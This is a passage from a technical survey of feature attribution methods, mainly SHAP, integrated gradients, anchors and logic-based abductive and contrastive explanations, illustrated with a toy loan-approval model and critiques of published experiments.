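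Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders introduces error. For the loan applicant, the estimate of income's score is the share of sampled orders in which income comes before the guarantor. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.05, and halving it takes 400 orders. *Shapley Values* (2025) studies a refinement called paired sampling, which for random orders means using each order together with its reverse. In the loan model, one such pair gives the exact score, 1/2. Pairing does not remove the randomness that comes from the background rows, the data from which SHAP takes its substitutes for missing features. Users usually draw a small sample of these rows, and a new sample slightly changes the value function.

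### The same prediction, explained five times

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations vary from run to run. They trained five kinds of model on four public datasets, two about credit, one about income and one about diabetes. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every prediction in a test set five times, each time with a fresh sample of 100 background rows, the number SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. They then compared all ten pairs of runs for each prediction.

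The table gives their results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with KernelSHAP and randomly chosen background rows.

| Dataset | Predictions tested | Pairs of runs with different top features | Predictions whose top feature changed in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

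Give Me Some Credit is a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments. It has ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions. KernelSHAP used all of them, which suggests that the background rows caused the disagreement. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP sampled at most 1,024, so the disagreement there could come from the background rows, the sampling of coalitions, or both.

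Hwang and colleagues used a common check, measuring the overall distance between two lists of scores, and found almost no pair further apart than their benchmark for random variation. This check alone would have missed the problem, because small changes are enough to reorder features with nearly equal scores.

One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk. Across five runs, the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th, and no feature reached the top three more than three times. Two of the runs had no top-three feature in common. A lender that took the principal reasons for its letter from a single run could give this applicant different reasons after another run, even though neither the model nor the application had changed.

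Using more background rows makes the top-ranked features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. But more rows require more computing time, and explaining the 9,000 test cases once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor even with 100 rows.

A remedy that needs less computation is to replace the random rows with the centres of 100 clusters, which makes the runs agree much more. But for a decision tree on the same dataset, 89% of the explanations made this way had different top three features from the explanation that used all the training data, compared with 6% for random rows. The cluster centres define a slightly different value function, and the runs agree on the Shapley values for that function. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the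 ranks vary.

### Contributions that cancel

Exact Shapley values can also mislead. If a feature raises the prediction in some orders and lowers it in others, its positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that a feature that influences a decision may therefore score close to zero.

Lundberg and Lee used a model of this kind in a study of people's intuitions. It gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for either a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1.

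Suppose instead that having both symptoms scores 0 rather than 2, and that the model adds 2 points if the patient is over 60. For an older patient with both symptoms, each symptom adds 5 points when it comes before the other and subtracts 5 when it comes after. Both symptoms therefore get a Shapley value of 0, and age gets all the credit. Yet if the cough cleared up, the patient's score would rise from 2 to 7. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a similar result for a logical definition of relevance.

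Amoukou and Brunel trace the problem to the value function. Game theorists generally assume that adding a member never lowers a coalition's value, but knowing another feature can raise or lower a prediction. Global Shapley methods that divide the explained variance avoid cancellation, because knowing another feature never reduces the variance explained.

They argue that cancellation can happen but don't measure how often it does. Their experiments concern the opposite error, in which features the model didn't use for a prediction receive credit. One of their models has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. It returns x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For an input with a negative x₆, the model uses only x₁ and x₂ in the sum. But in half the orders x₃ is added before x₆, while x₆ is still unknown and equally likely to select either sum, so x₃ contributes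 half its value. Its Shapley value is therefore x₃/4, while that of x₁ is 3x₁/4. With x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, the unused feature x₃ scores 0.225 and the used feature x₁ scores 0.15.

Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. If x₆ had been positive, x₃ would have mattered, and Shapley values are designed to average over such possibilities. The average will mislead a user who wants to know which numbers went into this particular output.

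Amoukou and Brunel tested three such models 50 times each. When a model used k features for an input, they counted how many of those were among the k top-ranked features, leaving out switches such as x₆. The shares for the three models were 41%, 30% and 44% with SHAP, and 53%, 43% and 44% with LIME. With their own method, R-LOCO, they were 97%, 86% and 67%. R-LOCO groups inputs for which similar features matter and scores each feature by how much the prediction error in the group grows without it.

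In the six-feature model, exact Shapley values would rank the used features in the top two about 80% of the time, so the figure of 41% is hard to reconcile with the exact formula. Some of the reported failure must therefore come from how the experiment estimated or ranked the scores, and the problem is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

### Do the axioms match what people want to know?

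Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms don't capture what people want from an explanation. They start with additivity, without which the Shapley value would not be unique. Game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. Additivity suits models that add up separate effects, where a feature's score is its weight times its distance from the average. The scores are much less informative for models that multiply features. If a model returns x₁x₂x₃ and the features are independent with averages of 0, every coalition except the full one is worth 0. Each feature then gets a third of the prediction, even for an input such as (10, 1, 0.1).

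Another complaint is that SHAP in its standard form explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, whereas people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. The average may be an outcome that nobody could receive. In the loan data it is 0.75, but every applicant scores either 0 or 1.

People are also selective about causes. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. Lipton thinks people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, which the other could replace. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference at odds with dividing the credit among all three causes.

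The conflict is partial. If a beetle has both mutations and missing causes count as 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the ranking agrees with Lipton. If the beetle has only one mutation, temperature and the mutation get 1/2 each, so temperature no longer ranks higher.

Lundberg and Lee had offered evidence that people think in Shapley's terms. They asked people to divide credit for the sickness score and the shared winnings described earlier, and the answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Contrary to Camburu and colleagues' account, the paper gives the number of participants, 30 for the sickness score and 52 for the winnings, and reports their most common answer, not a unanimous one. But the participants were told to divide the credit, so the study can't show that people would choose to explain an outcome that way.

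Finally, Kumar and colleagues worry that people will act on the scores. Suppose a model has one feature, x, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and returns 2 − (x − 1)². The average prediction is 0. A person at x = 1 gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. That person might try to raise x further, but the prediction is already at its maximum, and any change to x would lower it. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

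A defender can reply that SHAP is correct for a narrower task, dividing the difference between a prediction and a chosen reference according to the four axioms. *The Explanation Game* (2019), which predates the criticism, recommends using SHAP this way. The user asks a specific question, such as why a rejected application scored 0.28 when the accepted ones scored higher, and then uses the accepted applications as the reference. This addresses the complaint about averages because the comparison is now with real outcomes. The paper also concedes that satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee a relevant explanation.

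Kumar and colleagues point out that the reply doesn't make the scores a guide to action. The original lender's refused applicant has neither a high income nor a guarantor. When this applicant is compared with an approved applicant who has both, the Shapley values are −1/2 for income and −1/2 for the guarantor, which correctly divide the difference of −1. An applicant who read them as the gain from fixing each shortcoming would think that a guarantor could make up only half the difference, when a guarantor alone would secure the loan.

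## What stands in for a missing feature

A trained model needs a value for every feature. To measure what a high income adds to a prediction, an attribution method has to put something else in income's place, and the scores depend on what it uses. There are four main options:

- A fixed baseline replaces the feature with one chosen value, such as zero, black or the mean.
- Marginal sampling replaces it with values from the whole dataset, ignoring the features the method has kept, and averages the predictions.
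- Conditional sampling does the same but draws only from cases that match the kept features.
- Retraining fits a new model that never had the feature.

### Fixed baselines

Integrated gradients gave the loan applicant with both advantages a score of 1/2 for each when the baseline was (0, 0), an applicant with neither. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), an applicant with a high income and no guarantor, both scores are 0. Income gets 0 because it doesn't change along the path. The guarantor gets 0 because its derivative is 1 − x₁, and x₁ is 1 along the whole path. These scores are still complete, because the lender approves both applicants and the difference in output is therefore 0.

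For the stricter lender, f = x₁x₂, the same change of baseline moves the scores from 1/2 and 1/2 to 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey use this as their running example of methods that disagree without either being wrong. Unlike (0, 0), the new baseline also distinguishes the two lenders, because a high earner needs a guarantor only at the stricter one.

Integrated gradients always gives a score of 0 to a feature that equals its baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels in an image therefore get no credit, even if the network responds to a dark area of an X-ray. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or mean image. They cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero to a mean baseline could reverse the sign of most features' scores.

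The mean is also an imperfect baseline, because the prediction for an average case can differ from the average prediction. Suppose a model outputs 1 (approve) for applicants who earn more than 30,000 and 0 (reject) for everyone else. The mean income is 45,000, and the model approves 60% of applicants. The model outputs 1 for an applicant with the mean income, so an approved applicant's income scores 1 − 1 = 0 against the mean. It scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 against the average prediction for all applicants. The expected gradients method avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data.

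### Credit for a feature the model doesn't use

When replacement values are drawn from data, the choice of which data to draw from matters even for a very simple model. Let f = x₁, and let the dataset also contain a feature x₂ that the model never uses. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The input is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1, and the average prediction is 0.

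The methods give the same value for three of the four coalitions. The value is 0 when no features are known and 1 when x₁ is known, with or without x₂. The methods differ on the coalition that contains only x₂. Marginal sampling draws x₁ from the whole dataset, where its average is 0, so the coalition's value is 0. Conditional sampling draws x₁ only from cases where x₂ = 1, where its average is 0.8, so the coalition's value is 0.8.

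The Shapley values again average over the two orders in which the features can join. With marginal sampling, x₁ adds 1 in both orders and x₂ adds nothing. With conditional sampling, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.6. Feature x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4.

| What stands in for the missing feature | Value with only x₂ known | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
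| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline (2, 2) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Marginal draws | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Retraining, if x₁ is the best available prediction of the target | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The bottom two rows match because a new model that has only x₂ would learn to predict 0.8 for this case. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, checked this match on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken LSD, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. Shapley values computed from the accuracy of the retrained forests agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Few analysts could train that many models, and retraining doesn't measure what the original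 model relies on.

If the features were independent, conditional and marginal draws would be the same, and so would the scores, but real features rarely are independent. Papers also call marginal values interventional or off-manifold, and conditional values observational or on-manifold.

### The case for marginal values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that using conditional values is a mistake. The argument rests on the distinction in causal analysis between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we learn that x₁ is probably high as well. But setting x₂ to 1 ourselves tells us nothing about x₁, and the output of f = x₁ doesn't change. An explanation of the model should describe how its inputs affect its output, so the method should set the kept features and draw the others from their usual distribution,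 which is called marginal sampling.

Analysts usually don't know how the features affect each other in the world, but they don't need to know this to make causal claims about a model's output. Janzing and colleagues explain why by distinguishing an applicant's true income from the number typed into the model. The output is caused by the typed numbers, regardless of what determines the applicant's true income.

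A feature the model doesn't use can still get credit despite the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to players in the game. The model ignores x₂, but in the conditional game adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises the value from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ is not a dummy.

SHAP's inventors intended the marginal sampling in their software as an approximation to their conditional definition. Janzing and colleagues think marginal sampling is correct and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional definition make SHAP worse. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP default to the marginal approach they favor.

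Their experiments add less than their argument does. They explained linear models 1,000 times with each version and compared the scores with the answer they treated as correct, which was each feature's weight times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal scores were closer. But that answer is the formula for marginal Shapley values in a linear model, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer marginal values to a reader who doubts they are the right target. The experiments do show that the two versions can differ a lot on correlated data.

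The argument matters in practice for American credit notices, because conditional values could put a factor the scoring system never used among the principal reasons, and the CFPB doesn't allow that.

### The case for conditional values

Marginal sampling can combine feature values that don't occur together. In the example, about one in six marginal draws pairs x₁ = 1 with an x₂ below −1, while fewer than one in 700 real cases with x₁ = 1 have an x₂ that low. This does no harm here because the model doesn't use x₂. But a neural network might return almost anything for a 22-year-old with thirty years of employment, since its training data included no such person, and the marginal score averages in those outputs.

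Frye and colleagues measured how often explanations were wrong on synthetic data for which they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of points, the first five features were near the opposite value. They trained a model that identified the outliers without error, and counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal explanations failed a quarter of the time when the noise was lowest and two-thirds of the time when it was highest. They failed because combining features from two normal points with different hidden values produces something that looks like an outlier. Conditional explanations failed far less often, but the test favoured them because the researchers could sample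 from the true distributions.

Marginal scores also depend on how a model behaves where there are no data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then make the same prediction for every real case. At the point (1, 1), their marginal scores for x₁ and x₂ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9), while the conditional scores are (1/2, 1/2) for all three models.

Someone who wants to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature can exploit this. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores hardly changed. The zero is arguably correct, since the network no longer uses that column, but it would mislead an auditor who wants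 to know whether men and women still get different predictions.

Covert and colleagues argue, on more theoretical grounds, that only conditional sampling removes features in a way that fits the axioms of probability. If a prediction is the expected outcome given everything in the application, then the prediction from part of the application should be the expected outcome given that part. For someone with x₂ = 1, that expected outcome is 0.8.

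Nobody knows the conditional distributions of real data, so the analyst has to estimate one for every subset of features. Errors in these estimates change the scores. If the analyst in the example estimated the correlation at 0.6, they would report 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers have tried several kinds of estimator, from normal distributions to the pretrained networks in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Frye and colleagues found that the scores from TreeSHAP's original weighting by training examples roughly tracked the marginal ones, even though the method appears to be a quick way to get conditional values.

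Language models may offer a way round the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Guide Labs trained to predict randomly hidden words. The company claims that the model therefore has a learned input for "no information at this position", so masking a word to measure its effect doesn't take the model outside what it was trained on. This solution has to be built in during training, so it doesn't help with a model already trained without it.

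### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional values are right in general. The choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model, which calls for marginal values, or the data, which calls for conditional ones. The paper supports this with one application for each.

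In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced as many as ten features with their averages, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was more or less guaranteed, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the amount the output changes when that feature is set to its average. The test is still the right illustration for an applicant who wants to change the lender's decision, since changing a feature the lender doesn't use won't help.

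One study used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It fitted the response with lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment doesn't want to miss the dropped ones. Conditional values spread credit across the group, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal values.

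But Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by keeping marginal values and replacing lasso with elastic net, a regression that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the estimation needed for conditional values took six hours on a laptop. So changing the model may work better than changing the explanation, even for a user who cares about the data.

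Conditional scores are also awkward because they depend on which unused features happen to be in the dataset. Their linear model of five-year mortality used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features' shares shrank. In the small example, x₁ scores 1 if the analyst lists it alone and 0.6 if x₂ is also listed. This property can be useful for finding out whether a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates.

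The slogan has not ended the disagreement. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It proposes splitting each one into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through correlated features. Under this split, all of x₂'s 0.4 would be indirect. The paper still recommends marginal values in court and conditional ones in a hospital. Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, says the two kinds of value measure different quantities and neither is always preferable.

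### What to disclose

Readers can't tell what a feature's SHAP value of 0.4 means from the number alone. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, and stress that it is not an agreed standard. The table lists the items with an abridged version of their example, a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP.

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk illustration |
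| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing for display | 14 columns of a table |
| R3 | The baseline or reference data | 1,000 rows of training data |
| R4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Marginal |
| R5 | The path, or the choice of coalitions | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
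| R6 | Which axioms hold and which fail | All the Shapley axioms hold |
| R7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds | Exact, no sampling error |
| R8 | Whether scores change when the model or its training labels are randomised | They change under random weights |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Error of 0.012 under random noise |
| R10 | Known failures that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

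Items R3 and R4 cover the choices in this section in one line each. R10 is a warning that the choice matters here because two of the columns are strongly correlated.

The illustration also shows that it is easy to fill in the form and still miss something. "No sampling error" is true only for those 1,000 rows. Hwang and colleagues found that a fresh set can reorder the top features, so R7 should include how much the ranking changes. The entry for R9 lacks the required measure of stability.

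Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar routine when two methods disagree. It involves checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error in each. Only a difference that remains after all three checks counts as a substantive disagreement. The difference between the scores of 1 and 0 and the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would not count, because the two pairs come from different value functions.

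## Sets of features that settle the prediction

Shapley values and integrated gradients both give the loan applicant's income and guarantor 1/2 each, whether the lender accepts either advantage or requires both. Methods that return sets of features instead of scores can distinguish the two lenders. For an applicant with both advantages, the lender that accepts either has two sufficient sets, one containing only income and the other only the guarantor, while the lender that requires both has a single sufficient set containing both features.

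### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule made of conditions that the input meets. In the paper's example, a network rates the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". Similar sentences that contain both words almost always get a positive rating too.

A rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the same prediction as the original input. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. Both depend on the distribution from which the method draws the inputs. An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a threshold τ, which is 0.95 in the paper, and the method selects the anchor with the highest coverage.

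The table shows the possible rules for the applicant with both advantages. As before, half the people in the data have high incomes and half have guarantors, independently of income.

| Rule | Precision, original lender | Precision, stricter lender | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conditions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| High income | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High income and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

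The original lender has two equally good anchors, but the method returns only one. The anchor it returns also depends on the data. If 96% of people had guarantors, the original lender would approve 98% of people, and the rule with no conditions would pass.

For a complex model, the method has to estimate precision from samples, so the final rule meets the threshold only with high probability. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage. It concentrates its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. A search took Ribeiro and colleagues between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) aims to shorten this by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

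In another test, 26 students predicted what a model would do with new cases and could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of a model that predicts income, students with an anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68% for students with a LIME explanation. But the anchor group answered only 43% of the questions, while the LIME group answered 89%. For a model of reoffending, about 98% of each group's answers were right after one explanation. After two, the anchor group was much more accurate on reoffending and slightly less accurate on income. Most consistently, students with anchors answered faster and declined to guess more often.

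Anchors are least helpful near a decision boundary. When a model gave one person a 0.57 probability of a high salary, the anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions, so the rule applies to hardly anyone else.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for a small set of features that is enough by itself when every other feature is masked, usually by setting it to its average. The user chooses a threshold that the model's output must reach. The search works backwards:

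1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the output least, and repeat until nothing is left.
2. Restore the features, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features are one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another. Stop when they can't reach the threshold together.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and both loan features average 0.5. With both features masked, the original lender's formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Restoring either feature raises this to 1, so the method returns income and the guarantor as two separate subsets. For the stricter lender, restoring one feature gives only 0.5, so the method returns a single subset containing both.

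The subsets the search finds never overlap, which keeps the list short but can hide an alternative. Camburu and colleagues' example review, "Tastes good, refreshing", has two minimal subsets: "Tastes" with "good", and "Tastes" with "refreshing". Once the search has found the first and masked its words, "refreshing" can't reach the threshold alone, so the second is never reported.

Carter and colleagues tested the method on 422 networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. The subsets it found matched the known binding patterns more closely than the subsets from the other methods they tried.

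*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applied a faster version to photographs. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, stayed confident with 95% of an image masked, even though people could make out nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. The paper reports that such patterns are enough for high accuracy on test images, so they are real regularities in the benchmark rather than artifacts of the masking, though they are undesirable for a network to use.

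### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Neither method guarantees the prediction for every input. Suppose the original lender starts refusing anyone who has gone bankrupt, as one applicant in 200 has. For an approved applicant with a high income, "high income" is still an anchor, with a precision of 0.995, but the lender would refuse a bankrupt applicant with the same income.

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, but would no longer guarantee it if any feature were removed from the set. In symbols, a set X is sufficient for the prediction f(v) if f(x) = f(v) for every input x that agrees with v on X, and an abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set. If the applicant has a high income but no guarantor, the only abductive explanation is income together with the absence of a bankruptcy.

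A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values while the rest stayed the same. The table lists both kinds.

| Lender and applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original lender, both advantages | {income}, {guarantor} | {income, guarantor} |
| Original lender, high income only | {income} | {income} |
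| Original lender, neither | {income, guarantor} | {income}, {guarantor} |
| Stricter lender, both advantages | {income, guarantor} | {income}, {guarantor} |
| Lender with the bankruptcy rule, both advantages, never bankrupt | {income, bankruptcy}, {guarantor, bankruptcy} | {bankruptcy}, {income, guarantor} |

In every row, each set on one side is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every set on the other side. In the bottom row, for example, the minimal sets that intersect both {bankruptcy} and {income, guarantor} are {bankruptcy, income} and {bankruptcy, guarantor}, which are the two abductive explanations.

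*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) builds on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems to show that a set of features is sufficient exactly when it intersects every contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that do so. If a set X misses some contrastive explanation entirely, changing the features in that explanation can flip the prediction while X stays fixed, so X isn't sufficient. Conversely, if X isn't sufficient, some change outside X flips the prediction, and the changed features include a contrastive explanation that X misses. A similar argument shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that intersect every abductive explanation.

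A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. Such a feature is called relevant, and it is close to a difference-maker in Strevens's sense.

Contrastive explanations also give the refused applicant better guidance than Shapley values do. Here they are {income} and {guarantor}, so changing either feature is enough to alter the decision, while the Shapley values of −1/2 each understate the effect of either change. A contrastive explanation means only that some other value of the feature would alter the decision, and the applicant may not be able to make that change.

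### Finding an explanation with a solver

A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. To use one, an analyst translates the model into constraints. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) did this for neural networks, using linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The simplest algorithm begins with every feature fixed at its present value and tries to free the features one by one. Each time, it asks the solver whether any input that agrees on the fixed features gets a different prediction. If there is none, the feature stays free. If there is one, the algorithm fixes the feature again. Here is a run for the applicant in the bottom row of the table, with the postcode added:

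| Feature to free | Already free | Can the prediction change? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode | None | No | Stays free |
| Income | Postcode | No, the guarantor is enough | Stays free |
| Guarantor | Postcode, income | Yes, with neither advantage | Fixed again |
| Bankruptcy | Postcode, income | Yes, with a bankruptcy | Fixed again |

The explanation is the guarantor and the absence of a bankruptcy. If the algorithm had tried removing the guarantor before income, it would have kept income instead. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed to guarantee the prediction when more of the other features were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The result is minimal but not always the smallest possible set, which can be much harder to find.

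This takes one question per feature. A table with 14 columns needs 14 questions, but the chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,176. The difficulty of each question depends on the kind of model as well as its size, so no single size limit applies to all models. For decision trees the work grows moderately, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that even the full list of contrastive explanations can be computed in polynomial time. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) states that finding a single abductive explanation is computationally hard for some other kinds of model.

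For complex models, the software checks only a finite sample of the possible inputs, and the guarantee covers only that sample. This can give wrong results if the sample is the training data. For example, if nobody else in the data shares an applicant's postcode, the postcode alone counts as sufficient for the prediction, even though the lender's model never uses it.

### A model that SHAP ranks backwards

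Létoffé and colleagues judge SHAP against abductive explanations. One of their examples is a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, and x₂ then has no effect. So {x₁} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, and x₂ is irrelevant. For SHAP, with all four inputs equally likely, the coalitions have these values:

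| Known features | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | (1 + 1 + 3/2 − 1/2)/4 = 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | (1 + 3/2)/2 = 5/4 |
| Both | 1 |

Feature x₁ settles the output, but it adds 1/4 if it comes first and −1/4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Feature x₂ is irrelevant, yet it adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

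Changing how missing features are filled in doesn't correct the ranking. Marginal and conditional sampling give the same scores because the features are independent, and a fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives 1/2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

The exact zero depends on carefully chosen outputs. If the output 3/2 becomes 1.4, x₁ scores about 0.04 and x₂ about 0.24, so x₁ still ranks below x₂. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of yes-or-no features from four up, there is a model for which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one has a non-zero score. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same fault. These results show that such models exist, but not how often training produces one.

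The natural reply is again that SHAP measures something narrower than logical relevance, here how far each feature moves the expected output from the average. Learning that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected output, from 3/4 to 5/4, while learning x₁ raises or lowers it depending on what is already known. The scores are correct as measures of this movement, but they mislead the many readers who take a score of 0 to mean that the feature didn't matter.

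Létoffé and colleagues quote a different defence of SHAP, from Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who point to its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals and its more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and want the main conclusions of work based on SHAP reassessed. That defence doesn't address the counterexample, though the counterexample doesn't show that those conclusions are wrong.

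### Corrected SHAP scores

Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A coalition has value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, {x₁} and the full set have value 1 and the other coalitions have value 0, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, because fixing another feature never destroys a guarantee and so contributions can't cancel.

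The scores add up to 1 whatever the prediction was, and they are never negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the outcome. They also have the problem described at the start of this section. For an applicant with both advantages, income and the guarantor each get 1/2 for either lender, even though the underlying sets differ.

Requiring a guarantee can also give a large score to a condition that almost every applicant meets. For example, the lender with the bankruptcy rule approves an applicant who has a high income, no guarantor and no bankruptcy. Ordinary Shapley values are about 0.374 for income and 0.004 for the clean record, which 199 applicants in 200 share. The corrected scores are 1/2 each. Approval can't be guaranteed without the clean record, but few people would call it half the reason for the approval.

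For numerical outputs, the user must also choose a tolerance, the largest difference at which two outputs still count as the same. In the counterexample, x₂ is irrelevant if the tolerance is below 1/2. If it is exactly 1/2, outputs of 1 and 3/2 count as the same, so fixing x₂ at 1 is also sufficient, and the corrected scores become 1/2 each.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ranked SHAP's scores by absolute size or by signed value, the average overlap ranged from 0 for the digits to 0.84 for the iris dataset. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which fits the result for the digits but not for the irises. The comparison also treats the corrected scores as the right answer, so it measures how much the methods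 disagree, not which one serves users better.

### Probabilities of sufficiency and necessity

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace the all-or-nothing guarantee with two probabilities, taken over a distribution that the user chooses. For a condition c and a prediction y, they are:

- Probability of sufficiency: P(prediction is y | c holds)
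- Probability of necessity: P(c holds | prediction is y)

In the original lender's data, everyone with a high income is approved, so high income has a probability of sufficiency of 1. Only two-thirds of approved applicants have a high income, so its probability of necessity is 2/3. The condition "high income or guarantor" scores 1 on both. Necessity here is the share of approved applicants who meet the condition. It doesn't mean that a particular applicant would have lost the loan without the feature.

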